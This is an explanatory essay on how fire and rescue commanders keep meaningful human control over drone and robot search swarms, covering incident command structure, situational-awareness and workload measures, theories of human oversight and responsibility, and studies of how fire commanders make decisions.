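# Human command of sensing drone and robot swarms in emergency response

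## Incident command, situational awareness and sensing swarms

Fire and rescue services use drones and ground robots to inspect places that people cannot reach quickly or safely, such as a smoke-filled warehouse or a hillside at night. In the simplest arrangement, one person operates one machine. A sensing swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves. Someone gives the group an area and an aim, and it searches, maps and reports with little further steering. The officer in charge of the emergency acts on those reports. Whether that officer actually controls the swarm depends on how fire services divide up command, what each person in the chain of command knows at a given moment, and how much of the swarm's behaviour anyone can change once it is deployed.

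An invented case will help to keep these apart. At ten on a November night, a 71-year-old man with dementia has been missing from a care home for three hours. Around the home lie six square kilometres of wood, pasture and old quarry. Freezing fog, due at midnight, will ground all aircraft, so the air search has two hours. The fire service brings thirty drones with thermal cameras, and forty people search on foot. (In Britain the police normally lead searches for missing people, with fire crews in support. Here a fire officer commands, which keeps the example to one chain of command.)

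Each drone flies for about half an hour before it needs a fresh battery, so perhaps 24 are in the air at once. If each camera sweeps a strip forty metres wide at five metres a second, the group covers the whole area in about 21 minutes. Dealing with what the drones detect is harder. If each airborne drone flags one warm shape every ten minutes, such as a deer, a sheep or one of the searchers, the group produces 288 flags in two hours, or one every 25 seconds. Somebody has to look at them and decide which ones are worth sending people to.

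### One commander, many reports

Fire services organise these decisions through an incident command system, a standard way of dividing authority at an emergency. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) traces the American version to a collaboration between local, state and federal agencies in California in the 1970s. A senior official of the responsible agency sets the overall direction. One incident commander, or a joint command where several agencies share legal responsibility, turns that direction into objectives. The commander can delegate operations, planning, logistics and finance to other officers, but must perform any function that nobody else has taken on. At a large incident, according to FEMA, the commander manages the responding organisation rather than the emergency itself.

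British services work in much the same way. The commander of a small incident can walk around and watch the work. When the incident spreads beyond what one person can oversee, the commander divides it into sectors, which may be areas, such as the rear of a building, or functions, such as safety. Under London Fire Brigade's *Organisation at incidents* (2024), sector commanders choose how to meet the objectives agreed with the incident commander and report progress upward. They need approval to change the tactical mode (broadly, whether crews work inside or outside the hazard area), except when withdrawing from danger, when they may act first and report afterwards.

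The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), which publishes national guidance for UK fire services, treats the incident commander as the one nominated responsible person, who stays accountable for health and safety even after delegating tasks. NFCC's *Command roles and responsibilities* also requires a formal handover whenever command changes, so that everyone knows who is in command. In London, the incoming officer uses a set phrase, "I am taking over".

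In the night search, the incident commander aims to find the man before midnight without losing a searcher in the quarry. The commander passes this aim down to four sectors, three on the ground (wood, pasture and quarry) and one for the air search. At 22:25 the quarry commander reports ice on the upper path. The incident commander changes the plan, pulling the walkers back from the edge and asking the air sector to cover the quarry face instead.

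The structure works only while each officer can keep up with the people reporting to them. The number of people reporting to one officer is usually called the span of control. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, a course page on the National Incident Management System, puts the optimum at one supervisor to five subordinates but stresses that the ratio is only a guideline, because hazards, distances and the nature of the task all shift it. FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives a range of three to seven. The current edition of the national system dates from 2017 and still binds federal bodies. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01*, for instance, requires the department's staff to train in it.

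In Britain, the NFCC's *Organisation at an incident* explains that a manageable span of control protects a commander's awareness and decisions by preventing information overload, but it sets no numerical limit. London Fire Brigade policy ordinarily limits a commander to five lines of direct communication, and to as few as two or three when an incident is complex or moving fast. A commander can handle more when the incident is stable and there is little radio traffic. The brigade's *Incident command* (2022) states that too wide a span harms awareness, decisions, communication and, in the end, control of the incident. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, also defines the span by the lines of communication that one person can realistically maintain.

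The head count is therefore a proxy for how much communication one person can absorb. At one leader to five people, thirty drones with thirty pilots would need six team leaders and two more officers between those leaders and the incident commander. A swarm with one supervisor needs only one reporting line to the commander. This easily meets the guideline, but the guideline applies only to people and doesn't limit how many machines are behind that line. The number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance is a separate quantity, called fan-out.

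### Commander, supervisor and pilot

Three people in the search may be in charge of the drones in different ways. The incident commander sets aims and priorities for the whole response and usually does not operate any machines. The swarm supervisor, whom some studies call the operator or swarm commander, assigns tasks to the swarm, monitors it and reports to the incident commander. The pilot is responsible for safe flight. In a small team, one person may be both supervisor and pilot, while a large swarm may have several pilots.

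| Role | Decides | Sees at first hand | Learns from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Aims, priorities, where people on foot go, when to stop | The command post and a shared map | Nearly everything about the swarm |
| Swarm supervisor | Where the swarm searches, which detections to check and pass on | The swarm's map, its alerts, selected video | The state of the ground crews and the commander's reasons |
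| Pilot | Whether an aircraft can fly safely and when it must land | Position, battery, weather, nearby aircraft | What the search has found |

At 22:40, the supervisor's screen shows a flag at the east lip of the quarry, with a score of 0.62 for "person". The supervisor opens the thermal clip, sees a pale blur under a tree, hesitates, and radios, "Possible casualty, quarry, east side." The commander sends eight people without seeing the score or the clip, or knowing that the supervisor hesitated.

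Commanders have always relied on second-hand reports. London Fire Brigade's *Command skills* (2022) compares the commander's mental picture to a jigsaw, with some pieces from direct sight and others from memory, assumption and what crews pass on. A swarm adds a stage before the first human report. Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that software filters, fuses, scores and ranks the data before an operator sees any of it. The commander in the example is therefore acting on a person's summary of the software's output.

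This makes it important to check whose control an experiment tested. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) gave 31 participants a tablet and a swarm of 20 simulated robots, and asked them to help the robots reach a target while avoiding hazardous areas. The participants were doing the supervisor's job. Unlike an incident commander, they did not also have forty people on foot and a deadline to worry about, or have to judge the swarm from someone else's radio message. Much of the laboratory evidence on swarms also tests the supervisor's job, so applying it to the incident commander requires further argument.

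In principle, a common operating picture joins the three roles. FEMA uses the term for a continuously updated overview of the incident that all participating organisations can share. In the search, it is a map in the command vehicle showing the search areas, team positions and confirmed sightings. Two people can understand the same map differently, and adding more to it does not always help. FEMA warns that command teams easily and commonly receive more information than they can manage, and it suggests asking which decision each item supports. Its example of an item that fails this test is the boot size of every responder. In the night search, drone 17's battery level supports the pilot's decisions but not the commander's. A strip of quarry that trees hid from the cameras ought to pass the test for the commander.

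### Three levels of awareness

These people are trying to keep what is usually called situational awareness. Most researchers use the definition by Mica Endsley, an American engineer, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things in the surroundings. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together. Projection is anticipating what they will do next.

A commander at a house fire has the first level of situational awareness if they see brown smoke pushing out under the eaves and know that two firefighters are upstairs. The second level is realising that the fire has entered the roof space above the firefighters. The third is expecting the ceiling to come down within minutes, and getting them out before it does. Each level depends on the one below, but a failure can begin at any of them. For example, a commander may see the smoke clearly but mistake it for steam.

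NFCC's *Situational awareness* gives the same three steps as information gathering, understanding information, and anticipation. FEMA's definition covers identifying, monitoring, and comprehending information but omits projection, although the agency does ask staff to monitor developing hazards. The omission matters in a search because the commander often needs to anticipate the next half hour. If the man is lying still at the quarry and the temperature is falling, the commander needs to know which team can reach him first and by which path.

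NFCC lists drones and robots as information sources, alongside witnesses, site plans and closed-circuit television. That places them at the first level of situational awareness. NFCC adds that visual equipment helps only if the people who need the pictures can view them. The other two levels remain human work. London Fire Brigade warns commanders of "tunnel vision", which is attention stuck on one part of the scene, and of confirmation bias, the habit of ignoring whatever does not fit the current view. NFCC advises decision-makers who are away from the scene to keep questioning their assumptions and, where feasible, to go and look. A swarm supervisor can rarely go and look, because the drones are there to observe places where the supervisor is not.

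### How researchers measure awareness and workload

People can feel fully informed and be wrong, so researchers try to measure awareness without relying on self-reports. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter pauses the task, blanks the screen and asks questions that have a correct answer, such as which drone is nearest the quarry, how many are down for batteries, or which area will still be unsearched at 23:10. Wattearachchi and colleagues paused each five-minute task twice and asked 14 questions each time, covering Endsley's three levels.

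The method's strength is that it compares what participants believe with the facts. Someone must know those facts, which is easy in a simulator but nearly impossible on a dark hillside, and nobody can blank the screens during a real search. The pauses also interrupt the work, and after the first one participants may start watching for whatever they expect to be asked about next. The questions cover only what the researcher decided in advance was worth knowing.

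Self-rating is cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a person answers ten questions on a scale of one to seven after the task. Three concern understanding (U), three the demands of the situation (D), and four the attention the person could supply (S). The score is

U − (D − S).

A supervisor who rates understanding at 18, demand at 6 and attention at 20 scores 32 (18 − 6 + 20) out of a possible 46. The score would be the same even if the display had left out the quarry, because people cannot rate their ignorance of something they never noticed. Two of the three terms, demand and attention, are also closer to workload than to knowledge.

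Wattearachchi and colleagues used both methods, and the results favour SAGAT, whose questions have correct answers, over self-ratings. People with higher SAGAT scores tended to get their robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and remaining distance was −0.61). Scores for perception and projection correlated more strongly with performance (−0.64 and −0.60) than scores for comprehension did (−0.32). The self-ratings showed no significant relation to performance. However, the team concentrated on each participant's second attempt partly because more of the correlations there were significant, which tends to make the relationships look stronger than they are. They also report a correlation of −0.51 between the two awareness scores and describe it as agreement, but a negative correlation would mean that people who knew more tended to think they knew less. Either the sign or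 the description is wrong, so this figure is unreliable.

The same experiment shows the risk of inferring awareness from performance. With practice, participants did better when hazards were scattered, cutting their median distance to the target from 7.8 metres to 2.5, but did worse when hazards moved, as the distance rose from 2.4 metres to 9.5. Their overall awareness scores did not change significantly in either case. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe an older study in which fighter pilots had better awareness in a new aircraft but did not perform better on missions, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics.

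The standard questionnaire for measuring workload, the demand of a task relative to a person's capacity, is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also choose which factor mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. A factor's weight is the number of times it was chosen, and the score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and use the unweighted mean.

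A single workload rating at the end of a task doesn't show how workload changed during it. Ninety quiet minutes and five frantic ones may average out to a comfortable score, even though the man was probably found or missed in those five minutes. A low score also doesn't show that the search went well, because a supervisor who has given up opening the clips will report low workload too.

Body sensors can record signs of mental effort throughout a task, including changes in heart rate, pupil size, the electrical conductance of the skin and electrical activity in the brain. But a steep path or a fright also raises the heart rate, darkness widens the pupils, and muscle movement contaminates brain recordings, so a signal that is clean in a laboratory may mean little in the field. Errors matter more when a swarm acts on the readings. STEADFAST, the Dutch project for which Longo wrote, is working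 on swarms that adjust their own autonomy to the operator's estimated mental state, so a bad reading would change how much the person controls.

### What the swarm does alone, and what a person can change

Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a robotic swarm as a decentralised, self-organised group in which each robot acts on local information, without a central controller, and the group's behaviour emerges from the robots' interactions. Longo similarly defines a drone swarm as drones following simple local rules that together produce complex collective behaviour. By these definitions, thirty drones flown by thirty pilots are not a swarm, and neither is a light show in which a computer plans every drone's path in advance.

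In a search like the one at the care home, the software might divide the six square kilometres into 2,400 squares, each fifty metres across, and give each a probability that the man is there. Each drone would claim a promising free square nearby and radio this to its neighbours, which would go elsewhere. If two drones came too close, both would move apart. When one left for a new battery, its claims would lapse and the others would cover its squares without being ordered to. Meanwhile, an image classifier would score each warm shape on how much it looked like a person and flag those above a set threshold.

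These rules differ a great deal between swarms. The simulated robots in the tablet experiment homed in on their target by sensing a signal from it that weakened with the square of the distance. A man missing in a wood emits no comparable signal, unless perhaps he is carrying a phone, so a swarm searching for him has to cover the area.

Wattearachchi and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect ways for people to influence a swarm. Direct influence includes choosing the swarm's algorithm or steering a leader that the others follow. Indirect influence means changing conditions the robots respond to, such as the distance they keep from each other or virtual markers on the map. Their tablet offered both. A swipe pushed the robots near the finger, and a tap marked a square for the swarm to avoid.

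The supervisor in the night search can redraw the boundary, raise the probabilities around the quarry, close off airspace for a helicopter, send two drones back for a second look, or recall the whole group. The supervisor can also lower the detection threshold, but this produces more flags. The incident commander can change the aim of the search. If a driver reports seeing the man on the road at eleven, the commander can move the search with one sentence to the supervisor. It is harder to explain why drone 17 turned east at 22:52, because the turn may have resulted from a dozen small exchanges between neighbouring drones.

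Other settings are out of reach for the night, and some of them shape what the commander believes. After a drone passes over a square and finds nothing, the software lowers the probability there. If p is the chance that the man is in the square, and d the chance that the camera would detect him if he were, the new value is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 2% and d is 70%, one empty pass lowers the probability that the man is in the square to about 0.6%. Under thick trees, the true detection rate might be only 20%, so the probability would fall only to 1.6%. Suppose the developers fixed d at 70% for all terrain. After two or three passes, the shared map marks the wood green, for "searched", and the commander moves the searchers on foot to the pasture. The man may still be in the wood, even though the commander gave the order freely and the supervisor and the pilot did their jobs.

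## What makes human control meaningful

Suppose the fire service in the night search adopts a safety rule that the supervisor must confirm each drone detection before it goes to the incident commander. This puts a human "in the loop", meaning the system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. But with a flag arriving every 25 seconds, the supervisor barely has time to open each thermal clip, watch it and answer the radio. By eleven o'clock the supervisor may well be confirming anything with a high score and dismissing the rest. The software would then in effect be choosing which reports reach the commander, even though a person approved each one.

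Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person's presence alone does little to ensure meaningful control. The person may control one link in the causal chain but not the more important ones. For example, confirming the classifier's flags does not help someone the classifier never flagged. The person may also have too little information or too few options, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

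The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments use it for the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use force and be morally responsible for them. The phrase caught on before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built one on an account of ordinary responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. If machines count as part of the way people decide and act, the two requirements, now called tracking and tracing, apply to the whole system of people and machines.

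### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires the whole system, including both people and machines, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. Longo treats responding to facts and responding to reasons as separate tests, and a swarm can pass one while failing the other.

The test for facts comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. A thermometer passes a similar test, because its reading would differ if the room were colder. The map in the command vehicle fails because it can show the wood as clear when a man is there. The software uses a fixed detection rate of 70%, at which three passes would all miss a man only 3% of the time. At the true rate under thick trees, they would all miss him 51% of the time, yet the map turns the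 wood green after three empty passes. The man may be somewhere else, which would make the map right, but the commander still doesn't know that the wood is clear.

Image classifiers can fail without anyone noticing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs it was trained on had snow in the background. A classifier trained on pictures of people walking upright might do well in tests and then miss a man curled up on the ground.

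A swarm passes the test for reasons if its behaviour changes when the commander's reasons do. One example is the order to cover the quarry face after the report of ice. If the supervisor raises the probabilities there and drones arrive within minutes, the swarm is tracking the commander's reason. If the software rewards area covered per minute, the drones may keep leaving the steep face, which is slow to search, for open pasture.

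The reasons that guide a drone or swarm need not be the supervisor's own. A drone that stays out of a helicopter's airspace, whatever the supervisor wants, responds to aviation regulators' reasons, and this can still count as human control. Nor do the reasons need to be good, so a swarm that helped a commander spy on the neighbours would pass the test.

A service can also improve tracking without changing the drones, by keeping them out of situations they handle badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The equivalent here would be to leave the wood to the people on foot.

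Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be in control at the critical moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink.

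The supervisor cannot work out at eleven at night that 70% is the wrong figure for trees, and needed to find out before the shift. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. If the developers wrote in the manual that they measured the rate over open ground, responsibility for the green wood traces back to whoever decided to rely on that rate over trees, but if the manual gives no figure, it traces back to the developers.

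### Four ways for a supervisor to fail

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, so they do not show whether the person at the screen can do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions that this person must meet for oversight to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor can fail any one of these while meeting the other three.

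Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a supervisor knows that a wood needs another search and tries to order one, but the software queues repeat searches behind everything else, so no drone will go before midnight. Radioing a correction doesn't help either, because the command team works straight from the map and ignores corrections by radio. Sterz and colleagues call controls like these "pseudo-options".

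Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. Another supervisor might have working controls and a command team that listens, but no way of learning that the detection rate was measured over open ground. That supervisor could send the drones back but would see no reason to.

People have self-control, in this sense, if they can decide on a course of action and carry it through. A supervisor nineteen hours into a shift might know about the trees, decide on another search, and fall asleep before ordering it. Boredom can also weaken self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander.

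Finally, the person has to want to reduce the risk. Suppose the supervisor is rested, well informed and able to redirect the drones, but is also running the brigade's trial of the swarm and wants to report full coverage by midnight. A second search of the wood would make the swarm miss that target, so the supervisor doesn't order one.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and a measure that helps with one condition can harm another. Supervisors who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but they may stop overruling the software if they must file a report each time.

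### Blame without control

People can feel responsible for an outcome they could not change. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one. A simulated AI left all six available for one group and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions.

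People with only one available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups, but they felt less responsible for a crash. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. Two options were enough to remove most of this effect, since the groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly.

In the last situation, Faas and colleagues had arranged for the drone to crash whatever participants chose, so a menu of six actions gave no more control than a single button. The people with menus still reported feeling more responsible in the questionnaire that followed, although their answers may partly reflect earlier crashes that they could have prevented. The participants were probably not experienced drone pilots and nothing real was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a fire service. But the experiment is a good reason not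 to treat a supervisor's sense of responsibility as evidence of control.

Other people may make the same mistake about the supervisor. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Longo draws on, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that a much larger system produced, usually because that person was nearest to the machine. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

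Records can unintentionally create a moral crumple zone. Longo describes remote triage logs that show an operator approved a casualty's urgency category but not how uncertain that category was. In the night search, suppose one of the eight people sent to the quarry at 22:40 slips on the ice. The log contains the words "possible casualty, quarry, east side", a time and the supervisor's name. If it omits the pale blur, the score of 0.62 and the other flags waiting on the screen, an inquiry will find only that the supervisor made a bad call. Longo recommends recording the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome.

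A fairer log helps after a search. To correct an error during one, people need contestability, a practical way to challenge what the system reports. Longo cites several scholars who consider human control incomplete without it. An explanation alone is not enough, because a label such as "green: three passes completed" doesn't let anyone change the colour. With a contestable map, the supervisor could draw a line around the trees and mark them "not cleared". The colour would change in the command vehicle, and someone would have to decide whether to send drones or walkers. Longo would also give the people affected the right to challenge the system's reports. The man's daughter may know that he hides from strangers among trees, and there should be some way to add that to the map.

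Contestability is limited because it assumes that people can tell when the system's picture has become inadequate, a problem Longo lists among the open questions. People won't dispute a green square they have no reason to doubt, so a challenge button is useful only if the display gives some sign of uncertainty.

### Control at the moment of decision or across the system

People who agree that human control should be meaningful disagree about when humans must exercise it. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and others want a human operator to make a "near-time decision" before each attack. In a rescue, the equivalent would be a person examining each detection before anyone acts on it. Roorda, however, thinks commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following proper procedures before they launch it, even if nobody approves the individual attack.

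The best argument for making decisions during the operation is that plans go out of date. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) points out that instructions given in advance provide control only if the person giving them correctly anticipates what will happen. In its example, a drone follows a route that avoids a village's sacred buildings but then meets a funeral procession. The night search could go wrong in the same way. Before launch, the supervisor might tell the swarm to ignore warm shapes in the pasture because it is full of sheep. This would prevent many useless flags, but the swarm would also ignore the missing man if he walked into the pasture at 22:50.

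Giving the swarm only a goal, such as "search these six square kilometres", leaves it freer to adapt. But according to van Diggelen and colleagues, the person then needs to understand how the system turns goals into actions and to anticipate the conditions it will meet.

However, people cannot realistically control everything a swarm does as it happens. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, drew on published research, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists. It concluded that directly controlling the individual robots in a swarm is both impossible and counterproductive, so human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole.

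Frequent intervention can reduce control. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a review of research on military swarms, including unarmed ones, explains that operators struggle to judge a swarm's current state and that the robots take time to settle after an order. Repeatedly telling a half-scattered swarm to regroup may scatter it further, so waiting is sometimes the best choice, though that is hard to accept when someone is freezing.

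Meaningful control may also depend on choices made before the final decision. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that a focus on the final order to attack is too narrow, because analysts have already influenced which targets the commander sees. In the night search, the detection threshold similarly determines which shapes the supervisor sees. Verbruggen expects most military operators to control swarms by choosing from "playbooks" of ready-made tactics, and notes that these reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operator's. A supervisor who selects "woodland search" is likewise choosing the designers' method of searching a wood.

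Longo therefore spreads control across the whole life of the system. People should control the mission's purpose and boundaries, morally significant classifications, the rules for escalating problems, intervention where feasible, and the review afterwards. They need not direct every drone movement. Interface engineers would be responsible for showing uncertainty faithfully, operators for monitoring and intervening, mission commanders for objectives and acceptable risk, and the organisation for training and procedures. Longo's report is a literature review and does not test this division of roles on a working swarm.

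Longo also criticises Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven for assuming a person who can always intervene with full awareness. This seems unfair, since they say explicitly that a person can be in control without being close to the event in space or time.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because different decisions need different kinds of control. Nobody has to approve each turn that drone 17 makes, but someone who knows about the ice should decide, at the time, whether to send eight people to the quarry. Longo's scheme allows for this by reserving rescue priorities, acceptable risks to responders and exceptional cases for human judgement.

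### Does control vanish when many people share it?

If control belongs to everyone from the software developer to the review board, perhaps nobody really has it. When the man is found dead in the green wood, the people involved may all have truthful defences. The developers can say that 70% was correct for the terrain they tested, and the brigade's buyers can say that they relied on the developers. The supervisor can point to the training, and the commander to the official map.

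Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this possibility seriously. In one of their cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and knows they are answerable for its use, so the tracing condition is not met and human control is lost. They criticise Roorda's proposal on similar grounds, because requiring commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure that they do.

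They answer the objection by arguing that people can share tasks as long as at least one person has both the understanding and the responsibility. The brigade could appoint an officer to test the drones by flying them over a heated dummy under the trees in local woodland. If the drones detected the dummy 20% of the time, the officer would forbid anyone to mark woodland as searched from the air, train the supervisors accordingly and answer for the rule. Several people would still share control of the search, but the officer would have closed the gap between the developers and the commander.

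Longo weakens this reply by allowing "at least one responsible human or institution" to satisfy the tracing condition. In an institution, one department can have the knowledge while another is answerable, which is how control was lost in the weapons case. The stricter version, which requires an individual, answers the objection better.

Perhaps nobody understands a swarm well enough for tracing, either. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how rules for individual robots produce the behaviour of the group, and Verbruggen notes that checking each robot does not verify the whole. However, tracing requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, not to predict its every move. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to using a car's navigation system, where a driver needs to know roughly how it behaves but not how its algorithms work. Enough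 trials over real woodland could provide that kind of knowledge about a search swarm, but not for terrain or weather that nobody had tried.

Requiring a human decision at the last moment wouldn't solve the problem either. A supervisor who confirms every flag without knowing about the 70% setting gives the inquiry someone to name as responsible, but doesn't increase human control over the search.

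### Attempts to measure it

Researchers have begun to look for ways to measure meaningful human control in firefighting. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) examines an arrangement in which a robot identifies morally sensitive decisions, passes them to a person and makes the rest itself. In the night search, the software might choose flight paths but ask a person what to do about two promising flags when only one team is free. The weakness of this arrangement is that a decision the robot fails to recognise as sensitive never reaches the person.

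In the study, a focus group of five experts discussed how to measure control under this arrangement, and the researchers analysed the discussion for common themes. The experts thought it useful to quantify traceability, which the tracing condition requires, and saw situation awareness and performance as objective measures of parts of it. They also thought that results could help to verify control, but that the level of control depended on the reasons behind the results. For example, a team might find the missing man because the supervisor understood the map, or because a walker came across him by chance.

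Verhagen and colleagues then proposed a method in which participants work with the robot in a simulation. Researchers measure traceability during and after the simulation, both objectively and through participants' own judgements, then use interviews to explore the reasons for the results. Only trials can show whether a measure, even a sensible one suggested by five experts, distinguishes real control from apparent control.

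In the doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) then applied the method to simulated, morally sensitive situations. People preferred being more involved to giving the artificial agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. These findings are useful to designers, but they do not show that a person could have changed the outcome.

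The thesis also describes TEAMS, a system for a firefighting robot that someone would normally have to steer by camera, which is difficult in smoke. The robot proposes its next destination, explains the choice and drives there on its own. Verhagen evaluated it with people who used it in person and with experts and non-experts who watched videos. One limitation the thesis lists is its focus on pairs of one human and one agent. A proposal from one robot gives a person something specific to accept or reject, but a stream of proposals from a swarm would leave the supervisor as short of time as the flags do.

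### Signs of control

These theories and early measurements suggest some signs of meaningful human control to look for in experiments, exercises and real emergencies. Each sign can be confused with a similar one that is usually easier to record but is much weaker evidence.

| Sign of control | What would show it | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders take effect | After a change of aim, the swarm searches differently while it still matters | The screen acknowledges the order |
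| The picture follows the facts | If the drones miss a heated dummy under trees, the map still shows the wood as uncertain | The map is complete and up to date |
| People know the limits | Supervisor and commander can say in advance what the drones are likely to miss | They feel well informed |
| People catch errors | They reject wrong reports and keep correct ones | They confirm every report, or overrule many |
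| People have time to judge | They still examine the evidence in the busiest minutes | Their average workload is acceptable |
| Challenges get results | A correction changes the shared map or the next task | The system explains its output |
| Someone answers for the system | A named person knew its limits, could change how the service used it and accepted responsibility beforehand | The log shows who pressed "confirm" |

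## How fire commanders decide at real incidents

A swarm's reports go to an officer who is already making decisions, so their value depends partly on how that officer decides. Researchers who interviewed fire commanders or filmed them at work found that they decide faster and in a less orderly way than textbooks describe. In the textbook sequence, a commander gathers information, compares possible actions, chooses one, plans it and carries it out.

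### Recognising instead of comparing

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every point where the officer could have acted differently. They identified 156 decision points from 32 incidents, nearly all fires.

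Officers rarely compared options, although the researchers had expected them to compare just two at a time because a fire leaves no time for more. At 127 of the decision points (81%), officers recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works. They weighed options against each other at 18 points and had to invent a response at the other 11. By their own estimates, they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and many did not feel that they had made decisions.

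Klein and colleagues called the way fire commanders decide "recognition-primed decision making". The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and matches the scene to a prototype, a general pattern built up over many earlier incidents. The prototype gives the commander expectations about what will happen next and a queue of actions, starting with the most typical. The commander considers that action without comparing it with the others, often by imagining the crew carrying it out. If it seems workable, the commander orders it; otherwise, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next.

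One officer arrived at a highway overpass to find his crew holding on to a semi-conscious woman who had jumped and landed on the supports of a road sign. The usual rescue harness fastens from the front, but she was lying face down, and he could see that turning her over would endanger everyone. In less than a minute, he rejected the harness, thought of a strap and rejected it for the same reason, then thought of a ladder belt and ordered one. These belts, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, fasten from behind with one buckle.

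The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped out of it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised afterwards that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists. Recognition lets a commander act at once on a workable option, but that option may not be the best one. Klein and colleagues did not set out to measure how good the decisions were.

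Expectations matter as much as the queue of actions, because a commander can tell he has misread the scene when events don't match them. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what appeared to be the seat of the fire. The water did less than it should have, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

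Recognition also depends on having seen similar fires. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for a week, and crews from several small towns had never seen anything like it. They argued over options for two days, spent a third day planning, and then brought in consultants who saw at once what to do. This fire accounts for eight of the 18 decisions in which officers compared options.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on memory. An officer might easily forget an option he considered and dismissed within a second. The interviewers also had to infer a good deal, and sometimes suggested alternatives themselves to establish that a choice had existed. In their favour, they asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for other explanations only when officers could not describe any. Klein and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis drawn from the interviews, not a proven finding.

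### From assessment straight to action

Researchers who film commanders don't have to rely on the commanders' memories. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) used footage from the helmet cameras of UK incident commanders at 33 incidents, ranging from minor ones to major road accidents. They coded what the commanders said and did as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. For instance, "There's smoke issuing" would count as assessment, and an order to search the first floor would count as carrying out a plan.

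The researchers found that after assessing the situation, commanders were significantly more likely to go straight to action than to planning. They did this from the start of the incidents, when one might expect the most planning. This differed markedly from the models behind the official guidance of the time, in which a plan comes between assessment and action.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, offer two readings of the footage. Commanders may often have acted without a plan, because the situation prompted an action they had learned to associate with it. Or they may have formed and evaluated plans without voicing them.

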